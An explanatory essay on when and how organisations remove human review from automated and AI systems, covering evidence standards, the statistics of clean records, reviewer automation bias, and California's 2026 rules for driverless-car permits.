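# Removing Human Review from an Automated Process: What Evidence Is Enough and Who Decides

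## What a human checkpoint is and what removing one involves

A human checkpoint is a step at which a person must approve, or can stop, what an automated system is about to do. Examples are a doctor who signs an X-ray report drafted by software and a safety driver in a self-driving car under test. Organisations add checkpoints mostly because nobody yet knows how often the system goes wrong. Once the system has run for a while, the person starts to look expensive, and somebody has to decide whether the system's record is good enough to remove the checkpoint.

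In prior review, a person checks each output before it takes effect. For example, a city office might use an AI model to read applications for residents' parking permits and draft a grant or a refusal. A clerk reads each draft and approves or changes it before the applicant hears anything.

### How the person leaves

The office usually removes the clerk's review in stages. First, it sends letters out at once, and the clerk reads all of them the next morning (retrospective review). The reading takes as long as before, but the clerk can now only repair mistakes after they happen. That matters little when a permit has the wrong zone, but a good deal when the city has already towed a car. Next, the clerk reads only one decision in twenty, drawn at random (a sampling audit), and the job changes from catching errors to estimating how many there are. In the end, the clerk may see only the cases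 that the system flags as doubtful.

In that last arrangement, a person still handles the hard cases, but the software selects them, so a wrong decision with a high confidence score goes out without review. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, therefore pairs the review of low-scoring cases with a periodic random sample of all outputs. Offices that drop the random sample can no longer see the failures that their automatic checks miss.

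Published frameworks for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) describe a similar gradual reduction in human involvement. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has four levels, ranging from a person approving every action to the agent acting without approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) moves the user from approver to observer, who can do little more than switch the agent off. It lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at the approver stage. Practitioners seem to expect this reduction. One interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted people in the loop for now in the energy industry, but expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

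### What a removal needs

Others can check the removal of a human review only if the procedure specifies four things, rather than relying on confidence. The evidence standard is a statement of what the record must show. The sign-off authority is the person or body whose decision allows the change. The scope defines which cases now go through without review. The reinstatement trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which the review comes back.

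*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) summarises a plan that Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories proposed in 1943 for inspecting factory goods as they come off a belt. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row, called *i*, are free of defects, and then checks only a fraction, *f*. If one of those is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every unit.

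The US Department of Defense included the plan in *MIL-STD-1916*, its standard for accepting goods from contractors, and set conditions on its use. Sampling may begin only if all units have the same configuration and come from stable production. Full inspection resumes after one faulty unit, after a stoppage of more than three operating days, or when the product changes. If the fault is critical, inspectors must also go back and inspect everything made since the last good unit.

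The factory rules also specify who decides. For goods that arrive in batches, *MIL-STD-1916* allows lighter inspection only if ten batches in a row have been accepted, production is steady, and the government both considers the contractor's quality system satisfactory and wants lighter inspection. For the assembly of military field rations, the Defense Logistics Agency leaves the choice solely to the Military Inspector-in-Charge. The contractor has an interest in less inspection and cannot approve it under either rule.

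AI practice has nothing so settled. One of the closer attempts is the scheme that Weber and Taneja (2026) propose for their company's agents in *The Digital Apprentice*. An agent gains freedom one skill at a time. Before each step up, the rate at which humans correct it must have fallen and be below a ceiling, and a named person's authorisation must be on record. If corrections rise past a threshold, the system automatically withdraws the freedom, and the agent must earn it again with a new authorisation. The asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken promotion may do much more harm than a mistaken demotion, which takes up some of a clerk's time.

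*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports the general idea that developers can relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. It also acknowledges that governance lags behind how organisations grant and adjust autonomy in practice. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), lists when a person should step in, and which person, among the questions that are still open.

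### A threshold on paper

Covidence makes software for systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the published research on a question. Much of the work is screening, in which people read long lists of references and discard the irrelevant ones. Covidence built an AI feature that would discard some references before anyone saw them. The company estimated that the feature would have cut manual screening by about 18%.

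The company uses a matrix, published in Covidence's *Beyond evaluation*, to decide such cases. One axis rates the impact of an error as none, moderate or catastrophic. The other shows how much the human still does, from making every decision, to accepting or rejecting the software's suggestions, to only auditing its decisions. The model must perform better as errors become more serious and the human does less. A feature that suggests a study's sponsor for a reviewer to accept or reject needed 80–85% on its two accuracy measures. It scored 92.2% and 100% on 107 studies, and the company launched it.

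Automatically excluding studies fell in the most severe category, where errors are catastrophic and a human only audits. Based on a survey of users, Covidence required recall, the share of relevant studies the system keeps, to be at least 98%. The model averaged 98.6%, but its recall in individual reviews ranged from 65.7% to 100%. Covidence could not predict which reviews would have low recall, and it did not launch the feature.

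The average of 98.6% was above the 98% floor. A manager who wanted to release the feature could have correctly said that it met the standard as written, because a percentage alone doesn't show whether it applies to the average review or the worst one. Covidence says in *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis* that the lower bound decides whether a model is safe to use. It also says that its matrix developed over time from release decisions like this one, so the matrix is more clearly a standard written in advance for later features than for those that shaped it.

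Covidence instead released a narrower tool that recognises randomised controlled trials. Independent evaluators had measured its recall at over 99%, with consistent results across reviews. Covidence offers it only for medical and healthcare reviews, the field it was trained on, and reviewers can restore anything it excludes.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the permit clerk has read 250 drafts and found no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero. A system that makes an error in one of every 500 cases, on average, will more often than not complete 250 cases without one.

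If cases are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that still fits the record, known as the 95% upper bound. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very nearly 3/*n* for any sizeable *n*. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may be tempted to think an operation safe because none of their own patients has yet come to harm. The upper bound is 1.2% for 250 clean cases, the threshold in Utah's programme of AI prescription renewals, and 0.3% for 1,000. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials needed to bound the rate below a given level, which is 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The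 same arithmetic works for miles driven without a crash.

The bound is an upper limit and a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it in later calculations to be conservative may lead to worse decisions. They prefer to combine the clean record with whatever else is known about the risk: "It is better to be candid than conservative". A single error among the 250 would raise the bound from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

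The rule also assumes that somebody fixed *n* beforehand and looked at the results only once. Suppose the permit system is wrong 1.2% of the time. A given batch of 250 will contain no errors only about one time in twenty, consistent with the rule's 95% confidence. But if the office tries ten separate batches and reports the best, it has about a 39% chance of finding one without errors. If it keeps checking until it sees 250 correct decisions in a row, the system will eventually pass, after about 1,600 cases on average. The first stage of Dodge's plan has this weakness, but the second compensates by continuing to sample and returning to full inspection after one defect. A removal that relies on a clean run without later sampling lacks that protection.

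Testers who check their results repeatedly can use a statistical bound that stays valid however often they check and whenever they stop. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) build such a bound for the chance that the next case brings a kind of failure nobody has seen so far. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. Getting that chance under one in ten took 3,045 sessions on average.

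#### Rare and severe errors

An office might accept a wrong permit zone in one case in 100, and about 300 clean cases would support that rate. It might accept wrongly cancelling a disabled resident's parking bay in no more than one case in 100,000. Supporting that rate by counting clean cases would take some 300,000 of them. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the error, and the errors people most want to rule out tend to be rare.

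In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean safety test, one with no failures, should lower the odds that an AI model has a given failure rate rather than one half as large. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 clean prompts lower those odds by less than a quarter. If the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 failures in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds.

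Testers can gather evidence with fewer trials by trying to provoke failures instead of waiting for them. In Kaur's illustration, a test triggers the failure 90% of the time in an unsafe system and 10% of the time in a safe one. One clean result from that test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand failure. But somebody has to know that the test separates safe from unsafe systems that well.

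Inspection standards account for severity by assessing each class of defect separately. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), an older standard, applies its rules for lighter and stricter inspection to each class, so a good record on scratches does not justify lighter inspection for faults that could injure someone. It also states that its sampling plans are unsuitable where defects occur at a rate of a few parts per million.

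#### Averages and changes

Pooling results can hide differences between groups as well as between kinds of error. If a review of 1,000 permit decisions finds no errors, the upper bound on the overall error rate is 0.3%, but if only 20 of those decisions concerned disabled applicants, the bound for that group is about 14%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three separately to age bands and to each sex. A permit office could do the same if it sampled enough cases from the small groups.

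All these bounds also assume that future cases resemble those in the sample and that the system hasn't changed. Li and colleagues note that if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one moment to the next, past results carry no information about future ones. A new model version, a redesigned form or a new district of applicants can each mean that the count has to start again. Weber and Taneja saw a mild case of this in a small pilot graded by an AI model. When they moved requests to an unfamiliar topic within the same profession, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, which gave little sign that the score for practical, usable advice was 0.770.

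### Three comparisons that people confuse

The claim that a system is better than its human reviewers may be a reason to remove them, depending on how the two were compared.

Suppose the permit system working alone gets 2% of cases wrong, and a clerk working alone gets 5% wrong. If the clerk reviews the system's drafts, catches half of its mistakes and adds none, the two together get 1% wrong. Removing the clerk would then double the number of wrong decisions that reach applicants, even though the system alone makes less than half as many errors as the clerk alone. If the city's rule allows at most 3% errors, the system alone meets that limit, and the office may remove the clerk knowing that errors will double.

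Comparing the system alone with the reviewer, with the system plus the reviewer, and with a fixed standard can give three different answers on the same day. The second comparison shows what removing the reviewer changes. It is also the hardest to measure, because it depends on how many errors reviewers catch, which may be far fewer than half, and on how often they spoil a correct draft. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate can mean that the system is competent or that the reviewer has stopped reading. They recommend slipping in test cases from time to time.

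The AI conference AAAI ran a peer-review pilot in which papers received an AI-written review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, which favours the AI reviews on the first comparison. Yet 49.4% of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would likely have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to find. Those answers bear on the second comparison and support keeping both human and AI reviews.

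The number of people removed also matters, because evidence for replacing one reviewer does not extend to replacing all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that replacing one human reviewer with an AI left the variety of a panel's criticisms nearly intact. A panel of three AI reviewers looked at 83% of the same parts of a paper as the human panel but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms.

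Organisations often also report the concordance rate, which is the share of cases where the system and the reviewer reach the same decision. A high rate does not show that the decisions are correct, because both can make the same mistake. The natural target is not 100% either, since Covidence puts agreement between human screeners at only around 80%. Covidence deliberately sets its fixed standard for automatic exclusion well above the human level. It argues that human errors vary from person to person and a second reader catches many of them, whereas a model may repeat one misunderstanding across thousands of records.

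### Four questions for any removal

To assess the removal of a human checkpoint, we need to know what the person did, what evidence the organisation offered and for which of the three comparisons, and who approved the removal. Two clerks can hold the same post, but losing one who rewrites a tenth of the drafts has very different effects from losing one who only clicks "approve". The removal may have been approved by a regulator, a manager with a savings target or the firm that sells the system, and sometimes it is hard to find anyone who approved it.

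The last question, what happened next, is the one organisations most easily lose the ability to answer. Answering it requires someone to keep checking results after the reviewer has gone. If a city stops sampling its permit decisions, it will hear about wrong refusals only when applicants complain, and it won't hear about wrong approvals at all.

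## What human reviewers catch, and what they miss

In the example above, which used invented figures, the permit clerk caught half of the system's mistakes and spoiled none of its correct drafts. In experiments, reviewers often catch less than half of the mistakes, and they also overturn correct outputs. The value of a checkpoint is therefore the benefit of the errors it catches, minus the harm from the correct outputs it overturns and the delay and cost it adds.

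### The value of a review

For one case, the average value of review is

*V* = *e* · *c* · *L* − (1 − *e*) · *o* · *M* − *k*

Here *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. *L* is the harm avoided by correcting an error, *M* is the harm done by spoiling a correct output, and *k* is the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay.

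*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which human involvement reduced errors on one task and increased them on another. People saw an AI system's answer and then gave their own. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People who saw its answers classified pictures of birds correctly 90% of the time, making 17 fewer errors per 100 cases than the AI alone. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right only 69% of the time, making four more errors per 100 cases.

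If each wrong answer costs $10 and each check costs $1, then per 100 cases human review gains $70 on the birds ($170 from fewer errors, less $100 for checks) and loses $140 on the hotel reviews ($40 from added errors, plus $100 for checks). The scores alone don't show how many errors the judges fixed (*c*) or how many correct answers they spoiled (*o*). The bird judges might have fixed 19 and spoiled two, and the hotel judges might have fixed six and spoiled ten. People working without the AI were right on only 55% of the hotel reviews, so a manager who compared that with the combination's 69% would have thought the combination a success.

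Review can correct a share *c* of the system's wrong drafts, but it can also spoil a share *o* of the correct ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and we ignore the time and money spent on checking, review helps only when *c*/*o* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the system's error rate. That threshold is 2.7 when the system is wrong 27% of the time, and 49 when it is wrong 2% of the time. At the 2% error rate, a clerk who catches half the errors must spoil no more than about 1% of the correct drafts for review to help. A reviewer whose *c* and *o* stay the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the system improves.

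A reviewer's habits probably change for the worse when errors are rare, because people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears. This is called the prevalence effect, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes it in people searching images of blood cells for abnormal ones.

### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

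Whether people or the AI performed better alone matters more for deciding whether to remove a reviewer. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. The results were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 0.35 figure is based on 171 of the 1,955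 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not report how the AI did by itself.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that tested 50 physicians on written diagnostic cases and also tested a language model by itself. Doctors with access to the model scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

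These are mostly experiments on tasks with a known right answer, and many of the participants were students or online workers. But in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

### Automation bias

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, in a study that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced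 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A deployed product would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so the study is evidence of how doctors respond to bad advice but offers little evidence of how often they would get it.

Experience seems to help reviewers catch AI errors, but how much is unclear. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

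Reviewers don't reliably learn from practice that a system is bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss hard reasoning questions with an AI model that gave consistently right, mixed or consistently wrong advice. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful model persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. A clerk who approves drafts and never hears how they turned out also lacks that feedback.

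The effort required to disagree also affects what reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they flagged as wrong accepted more errors. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than enthusiasts.

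### Reviewers of AI agents

An agent's finished work takes longer to check than a label on an image, and it tends to look complete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six small tasks to complete with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed those checks. Programmers missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

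Confidence was therefore almost useless as a sign of good review. Time spent was more informative. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Self-described advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners resolved 17%. A visible failure made programmers more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

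Better displays may not help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants supervised the agent as it worked out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result. The team then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

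Some users give up reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, since they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Those users removed a human checkpoint without an evidence standard or anyone else's approval. Because these are reports of trouble, they don't show how often the same choice did no harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users who do keep approving each action may be doing so out of fatigue.

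### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Laws and official guidance often require a person to oversee an algorithm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can do the overseeing. In a later experiment that supports this conclusion, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) found that hiring and banking professionals were as likely to follow an AI system's advice when it discriminated as when its designers had made it fair.

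Green argues that ineffective oversight does harm because it leads people to accept flawed systems. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence.

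The overseer also takes the blame when the system fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all faulted the investigators, though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, since they chose to use it. This problem would remain even if reviewers were good at their job, because leaders could still blame them when something went wrong.

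Green argues that agencies should have to justify in writing both the algorithm and the claim that people can oversee it, and then win public approval, rather than simply remove the person. Organisations would then have to justify keeping a human review as well as removing one, and few have done so. *meta-pipe* (2026), an AI pipeline for reviewing medical literature, requires human approval at five points, which the paper describes as building trust and not as "proven quality improvements".

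### What agreement statistics leave out

A defender of review can accept these numbers but object that the experiments count only errors somebody had already defined. Suppose the city redesigns its permit form and the system starts reading flat numbers as house numbers. A clerk who notices this on the third draft may prevent hundreds of wrong letters, yet the year's concordance rate will barely move. The formula can include such a catch only if *L* covers all the later errors it prevents, which nobody can estimate in advance. Green cites one encouraging evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that users often change their minds about what counts as a correct result as they watch an agent work, and for that reason expect review to stay important even as models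 improve.

Reviewers also take responsibility for decisions and hear appeals. As Detroit shows, responsibility means little when the person who holds it has no power over the system. Appeals help only people who know how to make them, and they come after the harm, as Green notes. Someone still has to hear them, but a city can keep a clerk for appeals and make a named manager responsible for the system without having anyone read each draft first. These duties therefore justify keeping people more than they justify keeping prior review.

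Skills are harder to keep without practice. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that automation can leave people with the rare, difficult cases while removing the routine practice that prepares them for those cases. The evidence from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a live video, is mixed. In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before the AI period and 30.0% after it. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations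 in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest decline.

The doctors in both studies kept doing the examinations themselves, but a clerk who stops reading drafts loses nearly all practice. The Norwegian result therefore offers little reassurance about removing human review entirely.

### Remove or repair

A low catch rate could mean that reviewers can't recognise the errors, or that they can but have too little time, no feedback or too many prompts. These causes call for opposite decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes ways to tell whether a review is working, including the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, how long they take compared with how long they need, and how often they override the machine compared with its known error rate. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and a clerk never overrides it, the clerk isn't reviewing its output.

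The office could plant errors both in the clerk's ordinary queue and in a test where the clerk has ample time and all the records. If the clerk finds most of them in the test but few in the queue, the office should fix the working conditions in the queue. If the clerk misses most of them in both, the office should find a different reviewer or remove the review.

A test with planted errors has to be fairly large to give a precise estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. Catching 10 of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, while catching 100 of 200 narrows the range to about 43% to 57%. Planting errors also makes them more common than usual, which may make the reviewer more attentive and the measured rate too high. The test can also include only the kinds of errors that somebody has thought of.

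Of the ways to improve human review, giving reviewers feedback has the best experimental support. In addition to the result from Jones and colleagues, programmers in Dissanayake's study resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work, though practice may explain part of the gain. Green reports that asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's can help. Allegheny County requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, which Green considers worth evaluating. The results from Beck and colleagues suggest that this requirement could backfire by making disagreement more work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regular practice without AI and using reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output.

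Theory also supports trying to repair human review before removing it. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with a person, but only because people count shared evidence twice, treating the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both relied on the same facts. In the model, people who combined the evidence correctly would always add something. In practice, a clerk who sees only the form the system has already read may have little to add.

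An office could also change which cases reviewers see. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, and gave its predictions too little weight because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those cases added almost nothing. An office that used this policy would still need to review a random sample of the confident cases, for the reason given earlier.

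The most direct evidence would come from randomly assigning cases to the system alone, the existing review or a repaired review, and having an independent judge score the final decisions. If the repaired review improves on the system alone by enough to justify its cost, the office should keep it. If wrong decisions would do too much harm even in a trial, the office can save each draft before the clerk sees it and have the independent judge score both the draft and the clerk's version, which measures *c* and *o* directly.

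## California's rules for taking the safety driver out

In California, a state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), decides when a self-driving car may operate without a safety driver. A company needs one permit to test a car on public roads with a safety driver, another to test it with nobody in the driver's seat, and a third to offer it to the public. When the DMV adopted new rules for these permits on 28 April 2026, it dropped the measure that outsiders had used for years to judge which companies were ready.

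### What the safety driver does

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety driver to sit in the driver's seat, watch both the road and the car's behaviour, and be able to take over immediately. Companies must train these drivers to recover from hazardous situations and may not use anyone convicted of driving under the influence in the previous ten years.

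A safety driver can step in while the car is driving but does not approve its actions in advance. A permit clerk who is unsure about a draft can put it aside until the afternoon, but a safety driver may have only a second or two to react, possibly after hours in which the car has made no mistake. People are bad at this kind of watching. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

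The driver's presence also makes the test record harder to interpret, because a year without crashes reflects how the car and driver performed together. The best evidence about the car alone comes from the times the driver took over, if somebody can work out what the car would have done otherwise.

### Counting takeovers

From 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report every year how far their cars had driven and how often they had disengaged. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes a disengagement as the safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or some other concern.

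Every year, journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company, with one disengagement per 18,050 miles against Waymo's one per 13,219. But Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. With so few events, its true rate could have been anywhere from about one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000, so its lead over Waymo could easily have been due to chance.

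More data would not have fixed the comparison, because the number of takeovers also depends on where a company tests and what it tells its drivers. Suppose two companies each run identical software for 50,000 miles. One tests in the centre of San Francisco, tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and records 50 takeovers. The other tests on wide suburban roads, asks its drivers to wait until they are sure, and records five. The second company looks ten times better. If it cares about the ranking, it also has a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer, which makes the testing more dangerous.

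Companies also had some say in which takeovers counted. The DMV's descriptions of the requirement differ. Its February 2026 release refers to failures and "other concern", while its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says the old requirement covered any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that left out routine takeovers would have had a much better figure than one that reported every takeover.

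Companies also did not have to report disengagements once they were operating under a deployment permit, and the reports left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. The latest report counts more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025. The previous year's total was 4,498,066 miles, less than half that of the year before, and 552,895 of those miles were driverless, according to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025). These swings are a poor measure of how much self-driving took place in the state, because a company's miles are no longer counted once it moves from testing to paid service. A bill in the California Legislature would have extended the reports to deployed cars, but it did not become law.

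The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". But they were the only regular public source of both takeovers and miles driven for every company testing in the state, and they described each takeover. Most of the objections concern comparisons between companies. A single company that kept its routes and driver instructions the same could show real progress from year to year, and readers could learn from the descriptions even if the totals meant little. The DMV could have addressed several of the flaws by defining a takeover more tightly and asking for miles by type of road.

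### Why the DMV stopped asking

The industry had opposed the requirement for years. In a letter, the RSI Coalition (2017) listed it among rules it considered unrelated to safe operation. When the DMV drafted an expansion of the requirement, the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety.

According to the DMV's final statement of reasons, companies argued during the consultation that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, especially in testing, so the number of disengagements is less related to safety than other measures are. The DMV accepted this argument and removed the reporting requirement, so the February 2026 report is probably the last full disengagement report.

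Several measures replace it, and companies report most of them monthly. In tests with a safety driver, companies must report each time the driver takes over because of a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that stops the car from driving reliably. In driverless operation, they must report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. They must also report crashes, miles driven and, during testing, sudden braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.

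The new takeover count closes one loophole by requiring companies to report a system failure even if a simulation predicts that no harm would have followed. But the count may miss the takeovers that best show what the car would do without a safety driver. Suppose the safety driver brakes because the software, though running normally, is about to drive around a police officer who is closing a lane. The definition includes cases in which the car's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and the form lists the actions of other road users as a possible cause, but companies could still disagree about whether this takeover counts.

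San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), raised similar worries about the December 2025 draft. It objected that companies would decide when a lane was "active", and therefore whether they had to report a stuck car. It also pointed out that San Francisco, where most of California's automated driving had taken place, has almost no roads in the speed range for braking reports. Finally, it asked for mileage by county and large city, because statewide totals make it hard to compare safety in different driving environments. Without that breakdown, miles driven in easy conditions can still hide problems in harder ones, as they did in the disengagement reports.

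The DMV, which decides whether companies can remove their safety drivers, had good reasons to distrust the old figure. But the companies that wanted to remove their drivers persuaded it to change what evidence it collects.

### The sequence of permits

The 2026 rules require companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). California had previously banned self-driving vehicles above 10,000 pounds, and Cannon reports in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (2026) that the ban had caused the state to fall behind Texas and Arizona.

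| Stage | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Without a driver, before driverless deployment | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Before a major change to an existing driverless permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

In each phase, makers of heavy vehicles may drive up to 400,000 of the required 500,000 miles in other states, if conditions there are comparable and the makers submit the same data. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles.

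A company must report its system failures and crashes from the year before it applies, but the rules set no maximum for either. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to certify that, based on its own tests, it is satisfied that its vehicles are safe to deploy. The company makes that judgment using its internal release criteria, which California does not prescribe.

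The DMV must then approve a testing application that is "sufficient", but it also determines what is sufficient, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. For deployment, the DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the vehicle doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules leave undefined. California's rules are therefore clear about who signs off and the minimum experience required, but they largely leave the DMV to judge whether the evidence is enough.

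#### What counts as a new system

The rules are clearer about what a permit covers. A company must apply again, with new test miles, to drive in a new area or on a new type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, change its days or hours, lift a restriction such as one on bad weather, add a new vehicle model, or change the level of automation. A good record on suburban streets in daylight therefore does not automatically qualify a company to drive on a motorway at night.

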